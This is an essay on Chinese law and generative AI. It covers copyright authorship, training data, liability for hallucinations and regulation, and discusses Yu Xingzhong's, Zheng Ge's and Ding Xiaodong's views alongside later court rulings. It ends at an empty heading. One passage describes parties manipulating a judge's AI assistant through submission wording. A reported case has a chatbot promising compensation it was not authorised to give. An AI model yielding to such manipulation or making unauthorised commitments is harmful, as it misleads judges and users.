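# Yu Xingzhong, Zheng Ge and Ding Xiaodong on the legal issues of generative AI

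## The 2023 discussion, its authors and the law at the time

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or code from patterns learned in existing material. Most people first encountered it through ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022 and that had more than 100 million registered users two months later, according to Tianjin University's *How Legal Community Takes on ChatGPT?*. The university's law school held a seminar on the chatbot on 10 February 2023. That year the journal China Law Review (中国法律评论) also published a written discussion in which three legal scholars, Yu Xingzhong (於兴中), Zheng Ge (郑戈) and Ding Xiaodong (丁晓东), examined the legal issues of generative AI, using ChatGPT as their example.

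A written discussion (笔谈 or 对话) is a journal format in which several scholars answer the same questions in writing. This one is probably titled 生成式人工智能与法律的六大议题：以ChatGPT为例, roughly "Six Issues of Generative AI and Law: The Example of ChatGPT". Searches turned up no text, abstract, catalogue entry or paper citing it, so the title, issue, pages, month and list of questions are unconfirmed, and the authors' views below come from their other writings and interviews.

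### The three authors

Yu is a legal theorist. He took his doctorate at Harvard in 1995, held a chair in Chinese law at Cornell Law School from 2012 to 2022 and then moved to the University of Macau. His profile page there, *Xingzhong YU* (2022), lists "intelligent technology and law" among his interests, along with constitutional law, social theory and the history and philosophy of law. He translated Ronald Dworkin's last book, *Religion Without God*, and published a book on digital literacy in 2022.

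Zheng teaches at the law school of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and worked on constitutional law and legal theory before he turned to technology. His essay 算法的法律与法律的算法 ("The Law of Algorithms and the Algorithms of Law") appeared in China Law Review in 2018, well before chatbots became a public topic.

Ding is a professor at Renmin University of China in Beijing and deputy director of its Future Rule of Law Institute. He works on data law and copyright. In *Deconstruction and Reconstruction of Copyright* (2024), he argues that copyright law should abandon its idea of the "romantic author".

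### How ChatGPT produces text

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In *ChatGPT及生成式人工智能现状及未来发展方向*, a survey from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Zhang Xi, Yang Xiaoshan and Xu Changsheng (2023) identify the three most important techniques as pre-training, in-context learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. Repeating this over an enormous body of text gives the model a detailed statistical picture of how people write. Because no one has to label the text by hand, Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and colleagues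 describe this stage as unsupervised learning in *从ChatGPT看生成式AI的合规挑战与应对*, a law firm's compliance note of 1 March 2023. When a user types a question, the model computes probabilities for the first token of the answer, selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The model can also learn a task from instructions or examples in the conversation without changing its internal numbers, which is called in-context learning.

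A system that only continues text converses poorly, so OpenAI added a round of human feedback. Cong Lixian and Li Yonglin, two copyright scholars in Shanghai, describe the procedure in *生成式AI的作品认定与版权归属* (2023). ChatGPT produces several answers to one prompt, and human labellers rank them from best to worst. The developers use these rankings to train a reward model that scores answers, then adjust ChatGPT towards answers with high scores.

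Most of the legal problems follow from this design. Training requires vast quantities of other people's texts, including copyrighted works and personal data. The procedure also has no step that checks a finished sentence against the facts, so it can produce a probable sentence that reads well but is false, which is known as hallucination. The law firm Zhong Lun (2024) points out that a wrong answer about law or medicine may lead a user to make a decision that harms their finances or health, and that answers can repeat errors and prejudices in the training data.

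It is also unclear who wrote the text. OpenAI's engineers built the model, the labellers ranked sample answers and the user typed a prompt, but none of them chose the sentences that appear on the screen. The model is a black box, meaning that people can see its answers but cannot easily trace why it produced them.

### Copyright: a human author and an original work

China's Copyright Law, last amended in 2020, protects original intellectual achievements in literature, art and science that can be expressed in some form. The author is in principle the natural person who created the work. A company counts as the author if it directed the work's creation, the work represents its will and it bears responsibility for the work. Copyright normally belongs to the author, so a text with no author in this sense has no obvious owner.

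The statute does not define originality, the degree of independent intellectual creation that a work needs, and Chinese courts have disagreed about how much to require. In *通用人工智能视野下著作权法的逻辑回归*, Ding Wenjie (2023), a Fudan University lecturer not to be confused with Ding Xiaodong, traces the split to two foreign models. French and German law require the imprint of the author's personality, while American law requires only a minimum of creativity. Chinese law took much from the continental tradition, and some Chinese courts set a demanding standard. In 2020, however, the Beijing High People's Court held in a dispute over sports broadcasts that originality is either present or absent and has no degrees. Much of what ChatGPT writes would appear to meet that test. Protection would then depend mainly on the other condition, that a human being created the work.

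The law on legal personality was fairly firm. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and bear duties, and the Civil Code grants it to natural persons and organisations. An older case from Changsha shows how courts treat everything else. The city's zoo sued over images of its dolphin show used in advertising for another attraction, Underwater World. The court held that the dolphins' movements were conditioned reflexes produced by their trainers, and that a dolphin could be neither a performer nor a copyright owner because it had no legal personality. A few Chinese scholars had proposed limited legal personality for AI as early as 2017, but Ding Wenjie describes theirs as a minority view. Mainstream scholars treated AI as a tool and debated whether its users had done enough to count as authors.

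Two courts ruled on machine-written text in 2019. In Feilin v Baidu, a Beijing law firm had chosen keywords and used the "visualisation" function of a legal database to generate an automatic report on film litigation in the city's courts. Its lawyers then studied the underlying judgments and wrote an article, which later appeared on a Baidu platform without permission. The Beijing Internet Court decided in April 2019 that the automatic report was not a work, because a work still had to be created by a natural person. It held that the article was a work because the lawyers had added their own analysis and expression.

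The Dreamwriter case had a different outcome. Tencent, the company behind the messaging service WeChat, used a program called Dreamwriter to produce a midday stock market report, which a company named Yingxun copied onto its website. In December 2019 the Nanshan District People's Court in Shenzhen held that the report was a protected written work. According to Cong and Li, the court considered both the report's outward form and how it was made, and traced its particular expression to the individual choices and arrangements of its creators. These were Tencent staff, who had selected the data, set the conditions that triggered an article and prepared the templates.

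The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because both courts looked for a human choice behind the words. The Beijing court found it in the lawyers' rewriting after the machine had done its part, and the Shenzhen court found it in the templates made before. Both were first-instance decisions, which do not bind other courts in China.

ChatGPT fits neither pattern well, because a user who copies out an answer unchanged has added nothing afterwards, and no one at OpenAI drafted the phrases beforehand. Cong and Li argue that the output is still a human intellectual achievement, because the labellers' preferences from the human feedback stage influence everything the model later writes. Under their proposal, the program's creators would hold the copyright in an answer to a simple prompt, and would share it with a user who contributed real intellectual effort.

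Ding Wenjie rejects this kind of extension. He compares it to treating a thesis supervisor as the author of a student's thesis. A supervisor may supply the topic, the structure and even the central argument without becoming the author, because copyright protects expression, not ideas. Where the machine supplies most of the original expression, he would leave the text in the public domain. His reading fits the existing law better. A labeller who ranked sample answers during training expressed a preference about answers in general, which is hard to describe as choosing the words of a text that someone else requests months later. Tencent's templates were much more closely connected to the article generated from them.

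### Copyright: the works a model learns from

Fair use (合理使用) is lawful use of a copyrighted work without permission. The Chinese statute lists the permitted purposes, such as private study, quotation and limited copying for classroom teaching or research, and any other exception must come from another law or regulation. Chinese courts therefore have much less room than American courts to decide that a new kind of use is fair.

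Cong and Li sort a model's training material by how much protection it has. Ideas are free to use. Works whose copyright has expired, such as the stories of Lu Xun, are free to copy, although the author's moral rights survive, including the right to be named. Works still in copyright are the problem, because loading a text into the system and converting its format are acts of copying. Recoding it for analysis may also count as adaptation, which needs separate permission. The listed exceptions hardly cover either act when a company does it for profit. Licensing is the usual solution, but the company would have to identify and pay the owner of every text in a collection too large even for the collecting societies that license works on authors' behalf.

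A developer who strictly obeyed the rules could either leave the field or train only on material that was free to use, and Cong and Li warn that training on such limited data may itself produce a biased model. They propose that the legislator create an exception that covers commercial training. By their reading of the statute, a Chinese company training a model in early 2023 had no safe legal basis for using most modern books and articles.

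### Liability for harm

If ChatGPT invents a criminal record for a living person or recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, someone may want compensation. The program has neither legal personality nor property, so the claim has to be made against a person or a company.

The default rule in the Civil Code, in force since 2021, is fault liability, under which people must pay for harm they cause only if they failed to take due care (article 1165). In some situations specified by statute, the law presumes fault and the defendant has to disprove it. Strict liability, a duty to pay whether or not anyone was careless, applies only where a statute provides for it (article 1166). The best-known example is a producer's liability for defective products.

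Liability therefore depends largely on whether a chatbot's answer is a product. China's Product Quality Law covers goods that someone has processed or manufactured for sale, a description that fits physical objects better than an online conversation. If the answer is not a product, the injured person has to prove fault, which is hard with ChatGPT because the provider did not write the false sentence and could not have reviewed it in advance. A claimant would have to show that better training data, better filters or a clearer warning would have prevented the harm, and the evidence for that is in the provider's own systems.

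The Code's rules for internet platforms do not settle the matter either. A platform that hosts users' posts can generally avoid liability if it acts once it learns of an infringement. ChatGPT's provider looks more like a publisher than a host because its own model generates the text, but it knows no more about each sentence than a host knows about each post.

### Rules on algorithms and synthetic media

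Chinese regulators had meanwhile issued administrative rules that did not depend on these questions of private law. Rules on online content, in force since 2020, forbid content producers to create or spread illegal information and require platforms to review what they carry. Zhong Lun observes that ChatGPT is both a producer and a platform, so both sets of duties would apply to it.

Two sets of rules applied more directly to generative AI. The provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. They mainly targeted news feeds, rankings and the dispatch of delivery riders, but their definition also covered algorithms that generate or synthesise content. Services able to influence public opinion had to file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The provisions on "deep synthesis", meaning synthetic media, took effect on 10 January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT's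 release. Regulators had written them with deepfakes in mind, but they expressly covered text generation and question-and-answer dialogue. Providers had to check users' inputs and the system's outputs by technical or manual means, manage their training data, and label content that might mislead the public.

A service like ChatGPT already fell under Chinese regulation in January 2023, at least formally. The rules dealt mostly with content control and the traceability of services, and did not settle who owns a generated text or who is liable for a false one.

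The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, then released draft rules specifically for generative AI on 11 April 2023, according to Lin's *Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?* (2023). The consultation closed on 10 May, according to Mayer Brown's *Gen AI* (2023), and the final version, the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August. If the discussion went to press before 11 April, anything Yu, Zheng and Ding wrote in it about regulation was advice given before the regulator had published a draft. If it appeared later in the spring or in the summer, they could have been responding to the draft's specific provisions. Because the month of publication is unconfirmed, we can safely assume only that all three had access to the law as it stood in March 2023.

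## Yu Xingzhong on authorship, responsibility, knowledge and regulation

Apart from the missing discussion, Yu addressed related questions in a 2019 talk in Singapore, a late 2022 book on digital literacy, remarks at a February 2023 round table on ChatGPT, and a magazine interview later that year. The talk and probably the book predate ChatGPT. These sources show fairly clearly what he thinks about expertise and regulation, but they give only part of his view on responsibility, and none covers copyright.

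### Technological realism

Yu began exploring the use of AI for legal reasoning in 1994. In his interview with UMagazine (2023), the University of Macau's magazine, he takes a "technological realist" view, avoiding speculation about utopian outcomes and looking for practical solutions based on what existing technologies can and cannot do. Most of the article is a reporter's paraphrase, so its exact wording should not carry too much weight.

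He had taken a similar position at the round table on 23 February. According to the University of Macau's *IAS Newsletter* (2023), he sought a middle ground between technological utopianism and a new Luddism. (The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.) He accepted that ChatGPT could already use language flexibly, and he described language as "the form of human existence". He wanted people to recognise the social problems the chatbot brought, understand the technology and apply it in ways that fit basic human values.

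A realist of this kind has to revise his conclusions when the technology changes, and what Yu observed in 2023 may no longer hold in 2026. Yu does not always limit his claims to existing systems, though. In the interview he also says that machines can never replicate empathy and morality, which inspecting those systems could not establish.

That claim rests on his legal philosophy. "The foundation of law should be moral principles," he told UMagazine. He thinks that rationality, rules and individual rights dominate modern societies, whereas ancient China also had rules but gave more weight to human relationships. He is writing a book on what he calls the philosophy of the heart, which concerns a social framework that would recognise people's emotional needs. Yu thinks that law needs a moral foundation as well as rules, so a machine without moral sense would lack something essential to a judge's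 work, however carefully it applied the statutes.

### Authorship

Yu's premises do not settle whether ChatGPT can be an author. He accepts that it uses language flexibly, and a system that can phrase things in new ways can probably produce text that passes the Beijing High People's Court's yes-or-no test of originality. His belief in the unique powers of the human mind would favour keeping authorship for people, but copyright has never required empathy or moral judgement, and it protects dull market reports as well as poems.

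Yu's view of the mind supports a rule on authorship only with another premise, such as that copyright exists to encourage people to create. Even then, Yu's statements would not help to decide whether a work should belong to the user, the developer or the public domain.

### Responsibility and the black box

Yu says more about responsibility in a 2019 talk, summarised in Singapore Management University's *Xingzhong Yu on Algorithms and Social Injustice* (2019). He borrows the American mathematician Cathy O'Neil's description of an algorithm as an "opinion embedded in mathematics". His examples include chatbots that harass women, algorithms that put more black people behind bars, and automated welfare decisions that scholars have compared to a "digital poorhouse". He also discusses the argument that a few dominant search engines with private interests favour some sites over others. The causes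 he lists include opaque decisions, data monopolies, human bias, the dark side of human nature and inadequate legal regulation.

Most of these causes are human, and one of his remedies, "algorithmic accountability", presumably falls on the people and organisations that build and use the systems. The argument depends on being able to trace a harmful result to someone's choices, which works well for a hiring program. If a company's managers used to prefer men and it trains the program on their past decisions, the program will learn to prefer men too. If many employers buy the program, it will repeat that prejudice far beyond the one department a prejudiced manager could affect. Yu seems to have this in mind when he warns in his 2022 book, as UMagazine summarises it, that the abuse of algorithms will make biases "more systematic".

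The argument works less well for a chatbot that invents a criminal record for someone. Nobody at the company believed the person was a criminal. The relevant human choice came earlier, when the company released a system it knew would sometimes make false statements. Yu's reasoning therefore supports duties on how companies design, test and release a model, but is less useful for deciding who pays for a particular false sentence. He does not choose between fault liability and strict liability in any of these statements.

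The black box makes either kind of accountability harder. In the 2023 interview Yu calls it a significant problem with AI in law, because most algorithms do not explain their answers and "explainable AI" has not matured. The problem is especially serious in law because courts have to give reasons, which a losing party reads to find mistakes and decide whether to appeal. When Yu entered the field in the 1990s, many legal AI programs consisted of rules people had written by hand, and a user could follow every step from the facts to the conclusion. Language models are far more capable, but they have no such list of steps.

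Whether the objection still holds in 2026 depends on what counts as an explanation. One kind is a justification, meaning reasons that support the answer. Machines now produce these routinely, so the complaint that AI gives answers without reasons no longer applies to the better systems. In a seminar at the University of Hong Kong (2025), Wu Yiquan of Zhejiang University described how Chinese researchers first built separate models for separate judicial tasks, including predicting judgments and writing the "court's view", the passage in which a court sets out its reasoning. They have since moved to large legal models such as Zhihai-Luwen. Its developers trained a general model further, refined it on worked examples and added retrieval, in which the system looks up documents and uses them in its answer. A lawyer can then check whether a cited statute exists and supports the point.

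The other kind of explanation is causal, and describes what happened inside the model to produce one answer rather than another. Yu's objection to this kind is still a good one. A model generates its stated reasons by the same process as the rest of its text, and they can be persuasive without describing what determined the result. Researchers can identify some of the internal patterns behind a model's answers and change its behaviour by altering them, but they cannot fully explain how a large model reached a legal conclusion.

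How much this matters depends on the purpose. Nobody can trace a judge's decision through the judge's brain either, and appeal courts manage by examining the written reasons. A good justification may be nearly enough for reviewing a single judgment, but it is a weak safeguard against hidden bias, since a biased judge or model can produce impeccable reasons. A model is easier to test for bias, because a tester can give it the same case a thousand times, changing only the defendant's ethnicity, and count the differences. That can reveal a bias even if nobody understands what causes it.

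### Knowledge and expertise

Yu is fairly optimistic about professional knowledge. He sees AI making significant progress in checking legal compliance, drafting contracts and predicting criminal sentences, and he expects that lawyers who can use it will replace those who cannot. He concludes that law students need digital literacy, by which he means skill with the tools and the ability to consider their effects on society.

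This advice assumes that the software still needs a competent lawyer to use it. If one lawyer with good software can do the work of five, digital literacy does little for the four who lose their jobs. At the round table, Xu Chenghong, the dean of science and technology at the University of Macau, raised the possibility of such replacement and said that people should consider it beforehand. Tong Io Cheng, the dean of law, thought that ChatGPT was breaking a human monopoly on knowledge, but also pointed out that it already made legal research and practice easier. In summing up, Yu took a middle position between enthusiasm and hostility, but did not discuss the number of lawyers.

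Yu's reservations about AI concern moral judgement and fairness. They do not depend on the popular claim that language models can only rearrange what people already know, so a machine that made an original discovery would not refute him.

His other argument about knowledge, from the 2022 book, concerns fairness. Technology companies that own the most advanced algorithms become much more productive, and people who can develop or use new technologies advance in their careers. Others lack the same access, and the "digital divide" between the two groups grows as companies compete to build better models. ChatGPT complicates this argument, because a free chatbot that explains a tenancy agreement in plain language may help a poor tenant more than a landlord who already has a lawyer. However, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and cheap access to a model gives users no share in the profits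 or control of the company that owns it, so the divide in ownership may widen even if access becomes more equal.

### The heir who killed his grandfather

Yu's strongest objection to AI in legal work is that it lacks moral considerations. He gives the example of a man who killed his grandfather to inherit his estate. The law allowed the man to inherit, but most people considered this morally wrong, and a judge eventually applied the principle of unjust enrichment to stop him. Yu argues that judges and lawyers need moral considerations to keep the law in line with social values. He adds that some researchers are trying to build moral principles into AI systems, but that current technology cannot understand the complexity of human moral reasoning.

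Yu does not name the case, but its facts closely resemble *Riggs v. Palmer*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. Elmer Palmer, aged sixteen, had poisoned his grandfather to stop him from changing a will that favoured Elmer. The will was valid and the state's statutes made no exception for murderers, but the majority refused to let Elmer inherit, on the principle that no one may profit from his own wrong. Two judges dissented, arguing that the legislature had laid down how a will could lose its effect, that the criminal law had already punished Elmer, and that a court had no power to add to his punishment. Unjust enrichment is a related doctrine, under which a court makes someone give up a gain they have no right to keep.

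The example does show that applying a rule literally can produce a result that almost nobody accepts. This is a strong objection to a program that only matches facts to statutory wording. Ma Changshan, a law professor in Shanghai, reaches a similar conclusion about AI in the courts in *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度*. He argues that in complex and difficult cases, algorithms can promote formal justice (treating like cases alike under the same rules) but can hardly achieve substantive justice (a fair result).

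To extend this to all machines, Yu needs a second premise, that a machine cannot recognise when a principle should override a rule. The case gives little support for that premise. The principle that stopped Elmer was an old legal maxim that earlier judges had written down and applied, and a language model learns from judgments and commentary as well as statutes. Ronald Dworkin, whose last book Yu translated, used *Riggs* to argue that such principles are part of the law. If Dworkin was right, the law never entitled Elmer to inherit, and a machine that had learned all of the law would have learned the principle too. In Yu's account, the law allowed the inheritance and morality intervened, which gives human conscience a larger role.

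Legislators can also turn the moral answer into a rule afterwards. Under article 1125 of China's Civil Code, an heir who intentionally kills the person leaving the estate loses the right to inherit. A simple rule-following program would now decide Yu's case correctly, but his point still holds for cases the legislators had not foreseen, where the program would fail.

A current language model can set out the facts of *Riggs*, the principle, the dissent and Dworkin's commentary in a few seconds, so Yu's statement is out of date as a literal claim about what AI can discuss. This does not prove much about moral reasoning, because the case appears in many textbooks and the model may be repeating them. A better test would use unpublished disputes in which a clear rule leads to a shocking result. Experienced judges would compare the model's reasoning with their colleagues' without knowing which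 was which. If the model did as well as the colleagues over many such cases, it would be hard to maintain that it cannot handle moral reasoning. Yu could reply that the model still did not comprehend what it wrote, but he would have to explain what difference that made to the judgment.

### Ability and authority

Yu himself says that moral considerations have no definitive right or wrong answer, although they must align with fundamental principles of human nature. This makes ability harder to measure. Seven judges heard *Riggs* and split five to two, and without a definitive answer, no one could show that the two dissenters lacked moral understanding. If several answers are defensible, it matters a great deal who has the right to choose among them.

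No test result can settle that, because the dispute is about what courts are for. A judge holds a public office, signs the judgment and answers to higher courts, and the legislature can change the law if it dislikes the outcome. One can believe that people facing prison or the loss of an inheritance are entitled to a decision from such a person, even if a machine would decide as well or better. Someone who cares only about accurate and consistent results would let the machine decide once it had the better record.

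Yu does not separate claims about human ability from claims about human values. In UMagazine he says that the human mind "remains unparalleled by machines", which is a claim about ability that evidence could test. In the next sentence he calls this a "belief in human values" that everyone should uphold. A case for human judges that depended on their being cleverer than machines would weaken as models improved. The claim about values is more durable, but it needs its own defence.

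Reserving the decision for a human is also harder than it sounds. In the University of Hong Kong's *The Judicial Mind of Large Language Models* (2026), the abstract for a lecture that February, the Zurich legal scholar Yoan Hermstrüwer describes models that have entered the courtroom as decision-aids, not decision-makers, but warns that the human judge "can only do so much". An assistant may introduce bias without the judge noticing, and the parties may try to manipulate it. A lawyer for the murderous heir, for instance, could word a submission so that the assistant's summary played down the killing, and the judge would then sign a decision the lawyer had shaped. Hermstrüwer explores whether holding a model to legal doctrine leaves less room for such manipulation. Anyone who shares Yu's view that moral judgement belongs to people would have to say which earlier steps, such as summarising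 the evidence or drafting the reasons, the machine may take.

### Regulation

Yu wants the government and society to intervene in time to make sure that people use the technology fairly and in line with fundamental human principles. His reasons follow from the digital divide, which he expects to keep growing without intervention because competition drives companies to build more powerful systems and the gains go to those who already have access. He assumes that the market will not spread the benefits widely enough by itself.

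He is much less definite about how strict the rules should be. In the 2019 synopsis he recommends a "cautious and enlightened attitude" towards AI. He suggests algorithmic accountability and legal supervision, but also better data literacy, greater awareness of data and consumer rights, and an end to techno-utopian thinking. About half of these suggestions concern education. He does not propose a ban, a licence or a particular regulator, and "fundamental human principles" would have to be spelled out in much more detail before a company could comply with them.

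*中國人工智能立法* (2026), a more recent essay on Chinese AI legislation in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, challenges calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation. It argues that such calls treat very different risks as if they would all arrive together, and ignore differences in stage of development, capability and setting. The essay divides the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, into 能, the ability to do things, and 智, roughly wisdom. It attributes many risks to a mismatch between the two, and argues that the law should aim to fit ability, wisdom and the task to one another.

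Yu describes this kind of mismatch when he objects to AI in the courts, where a system can predict a sentence but lacks the moral judgement that sentencing requires. Contract drafting needs less of that judgement and could have lighter rules. Yu's statements don't commit him to equally strict rules for every use. His call for timely action is also easier to defend for some risks than for others. Biased hiring and unfair crime prediction were already happening when he spoke in 2019, so a regulator who dealt with them then would not have been acting early.

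## Where Zheng Ge and Ding Xiaodong differ from Yu

Zheng's answers in the 2023 discussion are unknown, and the title of his 2018 essay indicates only his interests, so there is no basis for saying whether he agreed with Yu on any of the four subjects. Ding's views are clearer because he takes a definite position on authorship in his 2024 article on copyright, which also bears on the other three subjects. It is unknown whether that position develops or changes what he said in 2023.

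### Ding on authorship

Ding makes the ownership of AI output depend on whether a company may train a model on copyrighted works without permission. If the law treats such training as fair use, he would place the output in the public domain and give the company only lesser protection, through unfair competition law and a special right created outside copyright. If it does not, he would give AI companies the economic rights in copyright, such as the right to license copies for money.

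Suppose a company trains a model on ten thousand novels and the model writes a short story. If the company could use the novels for free, a magazine could print the story for free, although a rival that copied the model's output wholesale might still face a claim for unfair competition. If the company had to pay the novelists, it could charge the magazine. This seems fair, since a company that uses other people's work for free lets others do the same with its output, and one that pays has costs to recover.

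The weak point in Ding's scheme is the link between paying licence fees and owning outputs. An AI company can recover its fees by selling subscriptions, without owning what its users generate. In *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现*, Wan Yong and Li Yalan (2026) argue that copyright law only has to let the AI industry function normally and need not add further incentives. They think extra rewards would be hard to reconcile with the treatment of other industries and would discourage individual creators. In *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径*, Cao Bo (2026) separates payment from ownership. Cao would compensate the people whose works train the models, but would protect only compilations that someone has made by selecting and arranging outputs, not the individual outputs. This combination seems workable, but Ding's scheme leaves no room for it.

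It is also unclear which half of the scheme would apply in China. Cai Jing and Qiu Jiexin of the law firm Jincheng Tongda were still asking in November 2026 whether copyright law could excuse unlicensed training (*给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单*, 2026). By then, the Supreme People's Court had accepted training on publicly available personal data within reasonable bounds, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026). That helps a developer against a privacy claim but doesn't settle whether the developer can train on a novelist's copyrighted work without a license.

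Ding also attacks the "romantic author", the idea that a writer or artist creates something new alone, from an inner self. He says that traditional copyright theory relies on subjective creativity and on a sharp divide between humans and computers. He thinks both ideas were disputable before AI and are even harder to defend now. Existing law partly supports him, since a company can already count as an author.

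He would apply a copyright rule to AI output only where it serves a purpose, rather than grant or refuse copyright as a whole. Under this modular approach, a company might, for example, be able to stop others from selling copies of a generated picture but have no moral right to object when someone alters it.

*驳人工智能的作者身份论* ("Refuting the Authorship Theory of Artificial Intelligence") replies to this view of authorship by arguing that the author in copyright law is more than a leftover of Romanticism. It says authors take part in a cultural conversation and exchange meaning with other people, which an AI system cannot do as a member of society. One can therefore give up the idea of the solitary genius and still insist on a human author. This objection is strong against anyone who wants to call the machine an author, but weaker against Ding, who gives the rights to companies.

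Ding's proposals on signature apply the modular approach. Chinese authors have a moral right to put their names on their works, and Ding would give AI companies the initial right of signature over AI output. A company whose name appears on a text has a reason to improve it, to protect its reputation. He would make signature a duty under public law for output that poses a high risk to the public.

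Yu's belief that no machine equals the human mind is in tension with Ding's rejection of the human–computer division. This does not make them contradict each other about copyright, because Yu was talking about empathy and moral judgement. A person could agree with Yu that only humans should judge a murderer and with Ding that a company may own a generated advertisement.

### Authorship in the courts

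The Beijing Internet Court took a different approach in a ruling on 27 November 2023. A user named Li had generated a picture with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions, and posted it on social media. Li sued after another user, Liu, removed Li's watermark and published the picture elsewhere.

Chen Yuwen, a Shanghai lawyer, sets out the court's reasoning in *以中國大陸地區AIGC第一案為視角談人工智能及其生成物的著作權法問題*. Li had designed how the figure would appear, chosen and ordered the prompts, set the parameters and selected the final image. The court considered this enough intellectual investment to make the picture an intellectual achievement. It found the picture original because Li's adjustments reflected aesthetic choices and personal judgement. The model could not be the author, because the statute recognises only people and organisations as authors. RADII's *Beijing Court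 Rules AI-Generated Image Qualifies for Copyright Protection* reports that the court also denied copyright to the model's designers, who had taken no part in making this image.

An analogy with photography supported the result, since everyone accepts that the photographer, not the camera, is the author of a photograph. Liu had to apologise publicly and pay 500 yuan (about $70) in damages, according to CIPLawyer (2023). According to CMS's *China*, the court also said that Li should clearly name the AI technology or model used, on grounds of good faith and the public's right to know.

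Ding's scheme would have given the picture a different owner, either the public if training was fair use or the AI company if it was not. The court's disclosure rule is closer to his ideas on signature, but it applies to the user and serves to inform the public, whereas Ding's signature right would reward the company.

A court in Changshu, in eastern China, later protected another AI-generated image, known as "half heart", according to Technology's Legal Edge's *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (2025). Two decisions reported in 2025 went against the claimants:

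- In nearby Zhangjiagang, the court refused to protect three images of butterfly-shaped chairs. It required a user to document the creative process and show distinctive choices, such as refining prompts and adjusting parameters to change the initial output. The claimant lacked sufficient evidence, as Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025) explains.
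- In September 2025 the Beijing Internet Court announced a decision, already upheld on appeal, about an image called "Cat Crystal Diamond Pendant". The court held that people who claim rights in AI-generated works must explain their creative thinking, their prompts and how they selected and modified the results, as SLW's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* reports. The creator, Zhou, had no original records and offered only recreations made during the lawsuit, according to Linklaters' *China*.

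The pendant decision is consistent with the 2023 ruling, because the same court applied the same idea and asked for proof. The chair decision contains a more doubtful argument. PYMNTS notes that the court relied partly on the randomness of AI output and the claimant's inability to reproduce the images from identical prompts. But a photographer cannot photograph the same breaking wave twice either, and that casts no doubt on who took the picture. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise determined by a number called a seed, so a user who saves that number and all the settings can usually produce the same image again. Failure to reproduce an image may therefore show only that the user did not save the seed and settings.

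In *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护*, Zhang Jinping (2025) points out a deeper problem with the camera analogy. A camera mechanically fixes what the photographer has visualised, while a generative model transforms an idea "autonomously". If courts reward the idea alone, they abandon the rule that copyright protects only expression. Zhang would require a visualised conception, enough control over the model to make that conception an effective cause of the final image, and records of the process. The control requirement is the most valuable, because someone can type two hundred prompts, record them all and still have accepted whatever the model happened to produce.

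None of these decisions gives copyright to an AI company, so Ding's proposal would still be a reform. The decisions fit somewhat better with a belief in human creativity than with his proposal, though Yu never drew that conclusion.

### Responsibility

Yu wants the people who build and use algorithms to be accountable for them. Ding's signature requirement would help, because an injured person could learn whom to sue from the name on a risky text, but the requirement does not determine what that person must prove. Judging by these writings, the two men stress different parts of the problem and do not disagree about fault or strict liability.

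In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on when a provider is liable. A Shanghai company with exclusive rights in mainland China to Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, had found that a commercial AI website generated pictures identical or similar to the character. According to Chen, the court held that the website's operator had infringed the right of reproduction by copying Ultraman's original features, and the right of adaptation by adding new features to them. The court added that, under the Interim Measures, a provider should set up a complaints channel, warn users of risks, label generated images and take other reasonable care. The operator fell short of these duties and had to pay damages. The ruling kept liability based on fault but made fault easier to prove, because a claimant can see from the website whether it has a complaints channel.

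False statements are harder to deal with because no owner can compare them with an original drawing. According to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons (2026) in *金杜"中国AI案例地图"现已上线*, Chinese courts had issued final judgments on harm from hallucination by August 2026. In a Hangzhou Internet Court case that became public early that year, a chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university campus, then promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it had made a mistake. The court held that the promise did not bind the company, because a chatbot has no legal personality and the company had not made the promise itself. It classified the chatbot as a service, not a product, and applied fault liability. The user lost because they had not shown a lack of care by the company or any real damage.

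On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court announced a 24-article document, its first on AI disputes. Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026) reports that it adapts the "safe harbour" rule for internet platforms to generative AI. A provider can avoid paying compensation if it promptly deletes infringing content after receiving a notice. Si Yanli, deputy director of the court's research office, explained that providers can hardly foresee what users will type and cannot review every result, but can act once a rights holder tells them about a problem.

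This reasoning works better for a stored picture than for a false sentence. If a chatbot tells one user that a named teacher has a criminal record, deleting that conversation does not stop the model from repeating the claim to the next user. Preventing that requires a filter or a correction to the model. If the safe harbour required only deletion, the teacher would remain exposed, so its effect depends largely on what further measures the courts require after a notice.

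Chen's argument points towards stricter liability for developers. If users come to contribute almost nothing to a work, Chen would treat the AI's creators as the work's authors and make them liable for infringements, much as a manufacturer is liable for a defective product. This would give developers both ownership and liability, but liability need not depend on ownership. The Guangzhou court held the operator liable without first deciding that it owned the Ultraman pictures.

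A simpler argument for strict liability is that the provider can improve the model and spread the cost of accidents over all its customers, while an injured person can do neither. The main argument against it is that a chatbot will answer questions on any subject, so the provider cannot estimate the possible losses in advance. A presumption of fault would be a compromise, under which the provider would have to produce its test results and show that it had taken due care. Yu's complaint about the black box supports at least this presumption, because a claimant cannot prove fault in a system that nobody outside the company can inspect.

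Users are liable too. In March 2026 a Beijing court ruled against a person who had published AI-generated videos falsely claiming that a dead livestreaming host had relied on pills and alcohol to work. The host's agency had sued over the damage to its own reputation. According to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026), the court held that users must verify AI-generated content before they publish it, and ordered an apology and compensation. Yu's approach of tracing harm to a human choice works well here, because someone decided to post the videos.

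### Knowledge

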